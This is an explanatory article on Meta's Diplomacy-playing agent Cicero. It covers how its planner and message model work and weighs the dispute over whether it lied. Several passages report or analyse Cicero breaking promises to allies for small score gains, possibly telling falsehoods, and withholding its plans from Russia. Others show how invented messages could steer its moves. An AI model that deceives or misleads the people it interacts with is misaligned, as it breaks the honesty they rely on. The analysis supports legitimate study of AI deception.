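# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, and the dispute over whether it deceived people

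## The game of Diplomacy and what Meta claimed for Cicero

Cicero is an artificial intelligence system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before every move. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced it on 22 November 2022. By then Cicero had played 40 online games against people who did not know that one of their opponents was a machine, and had scored more than double their average. Its developers described it as largely honest, but outside researchers who later read the game logs called it an expert liar. To judge between these descriptions, readers need to know the rules of the game, roughly how the system worked, and exactly what the developers claimed, which others have often quoted loosely.

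### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Seven players each control a European power in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centers. A player may keep one army or fleet for each center they own. Russia starts with four units and everyone else with three. A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength.

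Each game year has two movement turns, spring and fall, followed by a winter in which players add or remove units to match the number of centers they hold. Before each movement turn, players talk privately in pairs. Then each player writes one order for each of their units: hold, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. All orders take effect at the same time, so players must decide whether to keep a promise before they can see whether their partner kept theirs. Players call this full-press Diplomacy, to distinguish it from the no-press variant, which uses the same board but doesn't allow talking.

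Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because a player can order a unit to support another player's attack. Suppose an Austrian army in Vienna attacks a German army in neighboring Bohemia. The two are equally strong, so neither moves. But if an Italian army in Tyrolia, which also borders Bohemia, supports the Austrian army, the attack has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. If Germany sees the attack coming, it could use an army in Munich to support Bohemia, which restores the balance, or to attack Tyrolia, which cancels the Italian support. The Austrian and Italian orders in this example come from a diagram in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that presented Cicero in *Science* in December 2022.

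A power with three or four units will rarely outnumber a neighbor by itself. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, noted that players often cannot make effective progress alone, so they have to look for agreements or temporary alliances. For example, Austria needs Italy's army and can offer only a promise in return.

Italy may break its promise. Austria sees Italy's order only when everyone else does, and by then the army in Tyrolia may have moved into Trieste, an Austrian supply center left empty because Austria trusted Italy. Players call this a stab, and no rule forbids it or compensates the victim.

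### How the score works

Most games end without an outright winner, either because the survivors agree to stop or because the organizers have set a final year. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, and a method called sum-of-squares scoring then divided the points. Each player's share is the square of that player's center count, divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

share of player *i* = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₇²)

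Take a game that ends with center counts of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0.

| Centers | Squared | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42.0% |
| 8 | 64 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 36 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total: 34 | 238 | 100% |

The leader holds 10 centers, only 29% of the map, but gets 100/238 of the score, or 42%. If the leader takes one more center from the runner-up on the last turn, that share rises to 121/244, almost 50%. This late stab gains the leader between seven and eight percentage points, and the victim has no turn left to retaliate.

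The scoring also rewards a strong second place. In the games Cicero played, the runner-up in the example above would receive 27% and the last player nothing. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains Cicero's conduct partly by the game's steep payoffs and claims that a player gains nothing by finishing second rather than last, but that holds only for a game in which nothing but an outright win counts. The seven shares always add up to 100%, so the players as a group have nothing to gain from cooperating, but any two of them can both gain at the expense of the other five.

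### Lying, and why trust still pays

Anyone who plays Diplomacy has accepted that the other players may lie. Calhamer writes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that players "may say anything they wish, and nothing said is binding." Hasbro, which owns the game, advertises "negotiation, cunning, and deceit" on the product page for its *Avalon Hill Diplomacy Cooperative Strategy Board Game*.

How often people lie in Diplomacy depends partly on what counts as a lie. In one set of twelve human games, the players marked which of their own messages contained a lie. *PU-Lie* (2025), a study of automatic lie detection, reports that about 4.5% of the 17,289 messages are deceptive, or roughly 65 per game. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies in the same games by type, and deceptive statements about moves make up fewer than 1.7% of all messages, or under 25 per game. Neither figure would include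 a promise that the player meant at the time and broke later, and much of the argument about Cicero concerns promises that its developers say were of this kind.

Most messages in Diplomacy are true, even though the game is famous for betrayal, partly because players need allies. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) warn beginners that no one starts with enough strength to eliminate another player and that a consistent liar will end up without willing allies. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, Cicero's developers likewise wrote that the best players lie very infrequently because lying destroys the trust they have built.

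Perfect honesty is not necessarily the best policy. According to The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, honesty works surprisingly well unless your opponents know that you will never betray them. A neighbor who knew that could leave a border undefended and use the spare armies elsewhere, perhaps against you. Cicero's opponents had no such knowledge. The league hid usernames during play, so they could not easily recognize Cicero from an earlier game, and any reputation it had came from the current game.

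### What Cicero is

Cicero, which can only play Diplomacy, combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other six players will do and to pick Cicero's moves. The language model then writes messages that fit those moves, and filters remove messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or seem likely to hurt Cicero's position. The planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the most recent plan.

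Cicero uses a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next and can therefore also write. Meta's team started with a fairly small model, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), that had been trained on text from the internet. They trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy.net.

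Training a model to reproduce what people did is called imitation, or behavioral cloning. The team used it for both moves and messages. An imitation model of moves produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each action a player might take. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one per unit. A policy for Austria might give 40% to one set, 25% to another, and the rest to many others.

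An agent that only imitates human players is easy to fool. Meta's main announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad they agreed the agent's unit will leave Paris. In the human games, people wrote such things only after a real agreement, so an agent that merely copies human patterns might leave Paris even when no agreement exists and the move is a blunder.

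To recognize the blunder, the agent needs a way to judge how good a position is. It uses a value function, which is trained to estimate each player's expected final score from a given board. The planner can then compare two moves by comparing the positions they lead to, without playing out the years to 1908. Cicero's value function takes only the board as input, not the conversation.

Meta's team trained the value function through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program plays repeatedly against copies of itself and adjusts toward play that scored well. Self-play produced very strong programs for chess and Go, where a player has one opponent and no need to negotiate. It works less well when a player needs allies, because the copies can settle on habits that no human shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in no-press Diplomacy, where an algorithm that was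 superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly in games with several people. For Cicero, Meta's team kept self-play but penalized moves that strayed too far from human behavior.

### What Meta claimed about honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues made their formal claim about Cicero's honesty in the discussion section of the *Science* paper. They wrote that although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." They did not quantify "largely" there. Earlier in the paper, they made a narrower claim about Cicero's design. They wrote that Cicero bases its messages on the move it intends to play that turn, which "maximizes Cicero's honesty" but risks revealing its attack to an enemy.

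A second phrase, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab," is often quoted alongside the first but comes from a different source, a tweet by Mike Lewis, a Meta research scientist and one of the paper's authors. Neither the main announcement nor the shorter newsroom notice, Meta's *CICERO* (2022), contains the phrase or makes any claim about honesty. The phrase isn't on Meta's project page either. The closest statement on the company's website is a video caption on a page about the game, where Meta credits Cicero's strength as a player to "its use of honesty."

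Lewis tweeted that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take," according to the reference list of *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), the best-known critique of Cicero. Rock Paper Shotgun's report on the launch, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, also quotes his qualification that "sometimes it changes its mind..." The body of *AI Deception* shortens the tweet to a claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab "by attacking its allies." Park and colleagues added those last words, which change the claim. Lewis was saying that each message matches Cicero's plan at the moment it is sent. An agent could meet that standard and still attack an ally ten minutes later if it recomputed its plan in between.

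The developers said much the same on Reddit. MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind about its moves, but "it does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added in the same thread that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message it had meant. These statements are stronger than the one in *Science*, where "largely honest" allows for some lies. The tweet and the Reddit answers allow for broken promises but not deliberately false ones, so a single message that contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent would count against them, unless it was a malfunction.

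Journalists dropped most of the qualifications. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that the creators had intentionally removed the ability to lie. The Conversation reported that other players renege on their alliances but Cicero "always plays straight." Nobody at Meta had claimed that much in the paper, the tweet or the Reddit thread.

Meta's claims also concerned what Cicero wrote about its plans in the game, not whether it disclosed that it was a machine. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the people in Cicero's games learned only after the experiment that they had faced a machine. Brown and colleagues said they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players said they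 had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it.

After reading the game transcripts, Park and colleagues concluded that Cicero "turned out to be an expert liar" that broke its agreements and told outright falsehoods. They argued that in one game Cicero could not simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged with Germany to attack England before it offered England protection.

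## How Cicero predicted other players and chose its moves

Cicero's developers said that when it broke a promise, it had changed its mind. In practice, the planner had run again and ranked a different set of orders highest. The likelihood of this depended largely on how much weight the planner gave to what Cicero had already written, which Meta's team set at 0.003. This weight is a single number in the formula for a planning method that the team developed because neither self-play nor imitation was good enough alone.

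### Why self-play and imitation each fell short

Self-play succeeded in chess and Go because these are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A balanced game of this kind has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A program can find that strategy by playing against itself for long enough, without ever seeing a human game, and the strategy holds up even against humans whose habits are unfamiliar to it.

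That guarantee no longer holds once players need allies. Italy's order to support an Austrian attack on Bohemia achieves nothing unless Austria makes that attack on the same turn. The order's value depends on both players expecting the same thing, and many different sets of expectations would work if everyone shared them, so copies of one program playing each other can develop their own conventions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' convention rather than its own self-play solution.

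Researchers had faced this problem in no-press Diplomacy for several years. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. The agent beat older rule-based programs, but according to Jacob and colleagues, the self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

Meta's team then tried self-play with no human data. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built DORA, the agent that was superhuman in the two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, one agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA also struggled against six agents trained on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria, stable patterns of play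 in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament in which DORA played against people and averaged 13% of the score, slightly below an equal share of one seventh. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed its games without knowing which agent was playing. One wrote that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, and another that it attacked too many people at once without considering that they would turn against it.

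Imitation has the opposite weakness. An imitation model predicts how people usually behave without representing why, so an opponent could talk it out of Paris by falsely referring to an agreement. Bakhtin and colleagues give figures for a similar case in the supplementary materials. The agent plays England, and the imitation model gives about 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening. Russia, which wants the army to go elsewhere, then writes: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gives 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium.

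As in the Paris example, the developers hypothesize that the model has learned that such messages and moves go together, but not that a real agreement causes both. The developers chose this one position to illustrate the problem, so it shows that a single false sentence could work, but not how often one would.

### piKL: human habits plus a reason to depart from them

The planning method, piKL, combines the two sources of information. It treats each player as someone who wants a high score but also tends to do what people usually do in that situation. Jacob and colleagues expressed this as a modified utility for each player *i*:

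Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score, which in Cicero comes from the value function. The anchor policy τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

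D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that are rare under τ. λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

For one player facing fixed opponents, this trade-off has an exact solution. Write Q(a) for the expected score of action *a*. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) must have the same value for every action. Rearranging gives:

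π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. piKL starts with the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that rises with the action's expected score. If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. A large λ therefore keeps the prediction close to human habit, while a small λ gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring action.

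However, each player's Q values depend on the other players' policies, which are not fixed. In each round *t*, piKL therefore computes the Q values against the current policies, applies the formula, and mixes the new policy into a running average with a weight of 1/*t*. Jacob and colleagues proved that these averages approximate an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantees are weaker for games like Diplomacy, so the evidence that piKL works there comes mostly from tests.

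To see the effect of λ, suppose that Italy has promised to leave Austria alone. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The imitation model gives a probability of 0.9 to Italy keeping the promise and 0.1 to an attack, and the value function puts Italy's expected score at 0.14 if it keeps the promise and 0.17 if it attacks. The odds of an attack are then:

(0.1 / 0.9) · exp(0.03 / λ)

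At λ = 0.1, the exponential is about 1.35, the odds are 0.15 to 1, and piKL predicts a 13% chance of an attack, barely more than the imitation model's 10%. At λ = 0.01, the exponential is about 20 and the predicted chance is 69%. The promise and the temptation are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how closely Italy sticks to human habit.

Jacob and colleagues tested different values of λ on 226 human no-press games held out of training. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation agent. At λ = 0.001, it beat planning with no anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. So a mild pull toward human behavior made the agent more human and also stronger, at least against opponents that played like humans.

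### Players who differ in how predictable they are

Using a single λ means modeling every player as equally attached to habit. For Meta's next no-press agent, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values and drew one from it in each round of planning. They named this variant DiL-piKL. Each value represents a type of player, from the conventional (high λ) to the calculating (low λ). Diplodocus then chose its own moves with the lowest value in the range, on the reasoning that its opponents didn't know which type they were facing.

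In the tournament where DORA came 32nd, 62 people played 200 games, with one agent in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of any player with more than two games, but the margins of error were too wide to show that either was better than the best humans.

One of the expert reviewers preferred a version of Diplodocus to any other agent as a partner, but wrote that "it does seem to reassess alliances every turn". As a result, the agent sometimes broke an alliance before it could benefit from it. No-press players can't make explicit promises, so nobody could accuse Diplodocus of lying. This matters for Cicero because it used the same approach to planning and added conversation with other players.

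### How Cicero planned a turn

The main change for Cicero was that its anchor policy, an imitation model, took in the conversation as well as the board. If Austria promised a move, the model predicted that move with higher probability. The rest of the planner then checked whether the move was in Austria's interest.

The planner first had to narrow the options. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with six units has roughly 300 million possible actions. For each player, Cicero drew 30 actions from the imitation model. It also drew up to 1,024 from a faster policy, which Meta's team had trained through self-play without dialogue, and kept the 30 most likely under that policy. This second set was meant to include strong but unusual moves that a sample of human behavior would miss. Cicero then ranked all 60 by their probability under the imitation model and kept the top 35.

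Next, Cicero predicted the other players' moves, one opponent at a time. Diplodocus had planned for all seven players at once, but that doesn't work when conversations are private. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the planner shouldn't predict that France will react to it. Cicero therefore ran DiL-piKL separately for each pair, itself and Austria, then itself and France, and so on. Each run took 256 rounds. In every round, the planner drew a λ and picked an action for each of the two players, filled in plausible orders for the other five, and used the value function to judge the resulting board.

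The λ values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0.001 to 0.3, with six in all. Applied to the invented example of Italy's promise, they give very different predictions:

| λ | Predicted chance that Italy attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% |
| 0.003 | 99.9% |
| 0.010 | 70% |
| 0.031 | 23% |
| 0.096 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| Average | 53% |

With these numbers, the planner would give the promise about a 50% chance of being kept, while the imitation model alone would give it 90%. Cicero guarded against lies by discounting a promise to the extent that the other player stood to gain by breaking it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in *Science* that no step in the planning classified a message as honest or deceptive.

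The six separate predictions still had to fit together. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Germany and France, who may have agreed in private that Germany will support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't tell which, but it can be fairly sure that the two sets of orders will match. Independent predictions would produce mismatched pairs half the time. To correct this, Cicero drew 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and gave each one a weight:

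weight = (probability of the whole combination) / (product of the individual probabilities)

Both probabilities come from the dialogue-free policy, which learned from human games what orders tend to occur together. If France and Germany each choose the Ruhr or Munich with equal probability but always match, each matching pair has a probability of 0.5, while the product of the individual probabilities is 0.25. A matching pair therefore gets a weight of 2, and a mismatched pair gets a weight of zero.

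Finally, Cicero chose its own action, the one with the highest value of:

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score against the weighted combinations, and τ(a) is the probability that a person in Cicero's seat would play *a* after the same conversation. This is the same trade-off as in piKL, because a policy that always plays *a* has a KL divergence of −log τ(a) from the anchor. The chosen action was Cicero's current plan, and the language model also used it as the basis for messages.

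The *Science* paper gives three examples of how England's reply changed Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and proposed a truce. When England agreed to leave the English Channel if Cicero withdrew its fleet, the planner predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and Cicero withdrew. When England replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, the planner predicted an attack with about 90% probability, and Cicero attacked Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast. In the third version, England asked Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. In these examples, which the developers selected, England's messages changed the planner's forecast, and the value function limited how much Cicero would concede.

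### The price of breaking an agreement

Now suppose that Cicero is the one who made the promise, with the same invented numbers. Its two options score as follows:

keep the promise: 0.14 + 0.003 · log 0.9 ≈ 0.1397

attack: 0.17 + 0.003 · log 0.1 ≈ 0.1631

Cicero attacks, because it would have kept the promise only if attacking gained less than 0.003 · log(0.9/0.1), or about 0.0066 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier scoring example, the leader gained more than ten times as much by taking one extra center on the last turn.

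Even a much firmer commitment would have added little to the price, because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability:

| Chance that a person would keep the promise | Chance that a person would attack | Gain needed for Cicero to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.0066 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0138 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0207 |

These thresholds are approximate, because the team adjusted λ to the situation. It multiplied all λ values by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would play a more human variety of openings. This would raise the threshold in the main example to 0.066. The team also scaled λ with the uncertainty of the position, because it had informally observed that people care less about small differences in value when the outcome is uncertain. If that scaling also applied to Cicero's own choice of moves, as the description suggests, the threshold could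 fall to about 0.0013 in a very settled position.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that although λ was small, it led Cicero to prefer actions consistent with the dialogue when several had similar predicted values. The anchor also ranked the candidate actions beforehand, so an attack that hardly anyone would make after promising not to attack might not be among the 35 actions the planner considered. If the attack was on the list, a modest advantage in predicted value was enough for Cicero to choose it.

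Cicero used a different standard to predict other players' moves than to choose its own. In the invented example, its planner gives another player a 53% chance of breaking the promise, but Cicero would break it every time in the same position. The developers wanted the dialogue to strongly influence what Cicero expected of others, while leaving Cicero free to depart from the typical human move when that move was a mistake.

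The small λ also protected Cicero from false messages. In the England example, a thank-you note moved the imitation model to 85% for Belgium. If the remaining 15% were all on Norway, the penalty for ignoring the note would be 0.003 · log(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005, so Cicero would still go to Norway if Norway were worth about half a percentage point more. Planning should stop most attempts to talk Cicero into a serious blunder, but Bakhtin and colleagues slightly overstated its effect when they wrote that it "eliminates this weakness." A false message could still change the choice between two moves of nearly equal value, or push a good move off the list of candidates.

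The formula treats a real promise and an invented one the same way, as text that makes certain moves more likely. A higher λ would therefore have made Cicero more faithful to its agreements but also easier to fool with agreements that never existed. To solve both problems, the planner would have needed some record of what Cicero had actually agreed to, which tuning λ could not provide.

Cicero also had no way to account for the damage a broken promise does to trust. Its value function did not take the conversation as input. It could reflect attacked players' tendency to fight back, but it would give identical positions the same value whether Cicero had attacked after promising peace or after promising nothing. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the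 rest of the game. The planner could pick up the best players' reluctance to lie only indirectly, from the human habits in the anchor, which it weighted at 0.003.

### Training without conversation

The planner needed a good value function, which Meta's team could not train from human games alone. The webDiplomacy data contained about 100,000 final results, and a final result is weak evidence of whether a position several game years earlier was strong. The team therefore generated more games through self-play, using piKL to penalize departures from human behavior.

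The copies of the agent played these games by submitting orders without exchanging messages, because simulating every conversation would have taken an enormous amount of computation. But people in full-press games coordinate through private messages, and a value function that ignores this will misjudge positions. For example, an exposed country may be safe if its neighbors act separately but doomed if they plan an attack together.

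Meta's team got around this by imitating the orders of all seven players jointly. When Germany supports a French move in a human game, the two have usually talked, and a model that learns to predict both sets of orders together will pick up the match without reading the messages. For self-play, the team used a version of piKL that works on these joint actions:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ)

Now *a* stands for the orders of all seven players, and τ(a) for the probability of that combination in human play. With 35 candidates per player there are more than 64 billion combinations, so the team estimated the result from samples. On every turn of a self-play game, the program computed an improved joint policy with λ = 0.03 and sampled the next move from it. It also trained the policy and value networks on the results. The human anchor stayed fixed so that the agents could not drift into their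 own conventions.

Tests between agents suggest that the value function learned something about coordination from this. Against six opponents that coordinated their orders in a human-like way, an agent using the new value function averaged 55% of the score, compared with 47% for one using Diplodocus's training method. Against a mix of agents that acted independently, it did worse, averaging 22% compared with 26%, because its value estimates assumed that the other players would coordinate.

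Cicero was never rewarded for a message in training, which matters for the dispute about its honesty. Self-play adjusted its orders and its estimates of positions, while its language model learned separately by predicting what people had written. Because the self-play games contained no messages, Cicero could not have learned by trial and error that a certain lie wins games or that breaking promises leads to worse results. Any strategic use of language had to come from the human messages it imitated or from how it selected messages during play.

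## How Cicero's messages were tied to its planned moves

Cicero's language model learned to write from people who sometimes lied, so simply copying them would have produced lies too. To address this, Meta's team gave the model a list of orders as an extra input and trained it to write messages that fit the list. During play, the planner supplied the list. If the planner chose to send an army from Munich to Burgundy, the language model received that order along with the board and the conversation.

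Bakhtin and colleagues call such a list an intent. It contains orders for the message's sender and recipient for the current turn and any further turns up to the next round of movement. They define a message as having intent *z* if *z* is the most likely set of actions the two players would take if neither wrote anything more. Using the word this way therefore implies nothing about a state of mind.

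### Why the human messages needed labels

To learn how intents relate to messages, the model needed examples of both. The webDiplomacy archive had the messages and the orders that players eventually submitted, but no record of the orders each message was about.

Simply pairing each message with the orders its sender submitted would have taught the model to lie. Suppose France tells Germany that it will stay out of Burgundy, then moves an army there. If that message were paired with France's real orders, the model would learn to send Germany such a message when it was about to enter Burgundy. Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that a later message may change the sender's plans, so even a sincere message may not match the final orders.

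The team instead labeled each message with the orders it implied. If France falsely promised to leave Burgundy empty, the label still showed Burgundy empty, so the model learned to write such promises when the plan was to leave it empty. The lie stayed in the training data but served as an example of an honest message.

A formula that Brown and colleagues give for a related purpose makes the idea clearer. Here *x* is the situation, *y* the message and *z* the intent:

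P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(z | x) is the probability that a person in situation x conveys plan z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that they word that plan as message y. Someone who lies about their moves conveys a plan other than their real one, so P(z | x) is the part that reflects lying. Cicero kept the human way of wording a plan, but set z to its own orders for the turn.

### The annotation model and the lie score

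Labeling 12.9 million messages by hand was impractical, so the team trained a second model to do it. This annotation model predicted a player's orders from a conversation. It learned from human games, where lies were a problem because they weakened the connection between what players said and the orders they submitted.

The team therefore tried to remove the turns in which someone had lied. They had no list of lies to work from, so they estimated how likely it was that a player would complain afterward. Each turn received a lie score:

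L = max over i, j of Σ_m P(i sends m to j | next turn's position, this turn's dialogue)

The candidate messages *m* were accusations such as "you lied to me last turn." The team took their probabilities from a dialogue model it had trained without intents. The formula adds up the probabilities of the accusations for each pair of players, and the highest total is the turn's score. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest a "truthful" subset.

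A high score means that an accusation was likely, which doesn't always mean that someone lied. A player who sincerely changed their mind might also be accused, and a false claim that the victim couldn't check might draw no accusation. The cut was also small, because 5% of the 20 movement turns in a ten-year game is one turn. The twelve human games whose players marked their own lies had up to 25 false statements about moves per game. If people on webDiplomacy lied at a similar rate, many lies remained even in the "truthful" subset.

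Once trained, the annotation model processed the archive one message at a time. Its input included the conversation only up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which the sender and the recipient each confirmed that they had entered their orders. These lines pushed the model to predict what the players would do if the message settled their discussion.

In an example from the *Science* paper, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France answers that the army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to "support you in." England's reply names no unit or region, but the label specifies that the North Sea fleet supports the army's move to Holland.

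To test the labels, the developers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders they mentioned, then counted how often the predicted orders included the marked ones. They added their improvements one at a time:

| Annotation method | Predictions that included the marked orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Adding the invented confirmations | 93% |
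| Training only on the "truthful" subset | 97% |

Removing the suspicious turns raised the labels' accuracy by four percentage points, or about eight messages in this test. The labels usually fit what the messages said, whether or not the messages were true. If the remaining 3% error rate held across the whole archive, nearly 400,000 messages were mislabeled.

The labeling method may have let some lies into the training data. The annotation model predicted the recipient's orders from only the conversation between the two players, but it predicted the sender's orders from the sender's conversations with everyone. Suppose France tells Italy that it is about to attack Germany, and tells Germany that it wants peace. The model might predict the attack from the message to Italy and label the message to Germany with it. The dialogue model would then be trained on an example of a player planning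 an attack and denying it. Brown and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### The lies stayed in the training data

Both critics and sympathetic readers have misunderstood the role of the "truthful" subset. Park and colleagues wrote that Meta trained Cicero "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset." The mistake still appears in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which proposes a way to classify research on deceptive systems and states that Cicero's developers "explicitly excluded deceptive training data."

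The team excluded lies only when it trained the annotation model, which Cicero did not use during play. It trained the dialogue model, which wrote all of Cicero's messages, on all 12,901,662 human messages except 20,563 set aside for validation. Brown and colleagues write that they used the annotation model to label "every message in the training data," so the lies were included. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the project, told Vice that the language model "needed to overcome the density of human lying in the training data," which would make little sense if the team had already removed the lies.

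Cicero's dialogue model was trained on millions of messages, including the usual human falsehoods, whereas a model trained only on honest messages would have had few lies to copy. The labels on Cicero's training messages corrected only falsehoods about the sender's and recipient's orders. If a player invented a rumor about Turkey or an excuse for a late reply, the label did not correct it, and the model learned to write such things as people do.

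The dialogue model also received the sender's skill rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, and during play the team always set it to 5 so that Cicero would imitate the better players. If the best players lie less, as the developers said on Reddit, this may have made Cicero a little more honest, even on subjects that the intents did not cover. The published tests do not measure this effect.

### Replacing the label with a real plan

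During play, Cicero filled in the intent before it wrote the message. The three parts of the intent came from different sources.

Cicero's orders for the current turn were the single action its planner had most recently chosen, so that its messages would match the moves it planned to make.

The recipient's orders were closer to a proposal. Cicero listed actions that the planner rated as reasonably likely and that a person might plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation. On both counts, an action needed at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely action. Cicero then picked the action on the list with the highest expected score for itself. The planner gave more probability to moves that were good for the recipient, so the proposals would often benefit both sides.

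Orders for later turns came from a separate imitation model rather than from planning. Given the current turn's intent, this model filled in what people would typically convey about the next turn. Brown and colleagues explain that this saved time, and that choosing the best future orders mattered less because the future position was so uncertain. When Cicero promised something for the next turn, it therefore had no plan of its own for the promise to match. A promise about the following year usually went beyond even the imitated orders.

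Cicero could be working from more than one plan at a time, although Lewis's tweet about its messages assumes a single current plan. In the league games, where players had five minutes to negotiate, the team ran a separate machine for the conversation with each player and another to update Cicero's orders. Each conversation machine restarted its work only when its own player wrote something, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate. A message to England could therefore be based on a plan from before Germany's latest message, even if the machine in charge of orders had already taken that message into account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be "slightly stale" in this way.

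### How closely the messages followed the plan

The developers tested the dialogue model on 126 situations from human games. Two expert players judged whether each message fit the board position and the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than an average person's. The experts were co-authors of the paper and had picked situations they found interesting, but did not know which version of the model had written each message. The last column, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts real human messages, so lower is better.

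| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intent (Cicero) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

Intents reduced the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to nine out of 126. The model without intents did fairly well because many messages, such as "What's the plan for Bel?", are consistent with almost any set of orders. These ratings describe the messages before any filtering.

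Cicero's messages can be consistent with its plan and still leave parts of it out, as another example in the *Science* paper shows. Cicero, playing England, plans to convoy an army to Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" When its plan doesn't include the move to the Barents Sea, it asks Russia the same question. Nothing in the message is false, but Russia can't tell from it whether the fleet is coming. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an analysis on LessWrong, reasonably concludes that Cicero "can definitely withhold information, and it can kind of lie."

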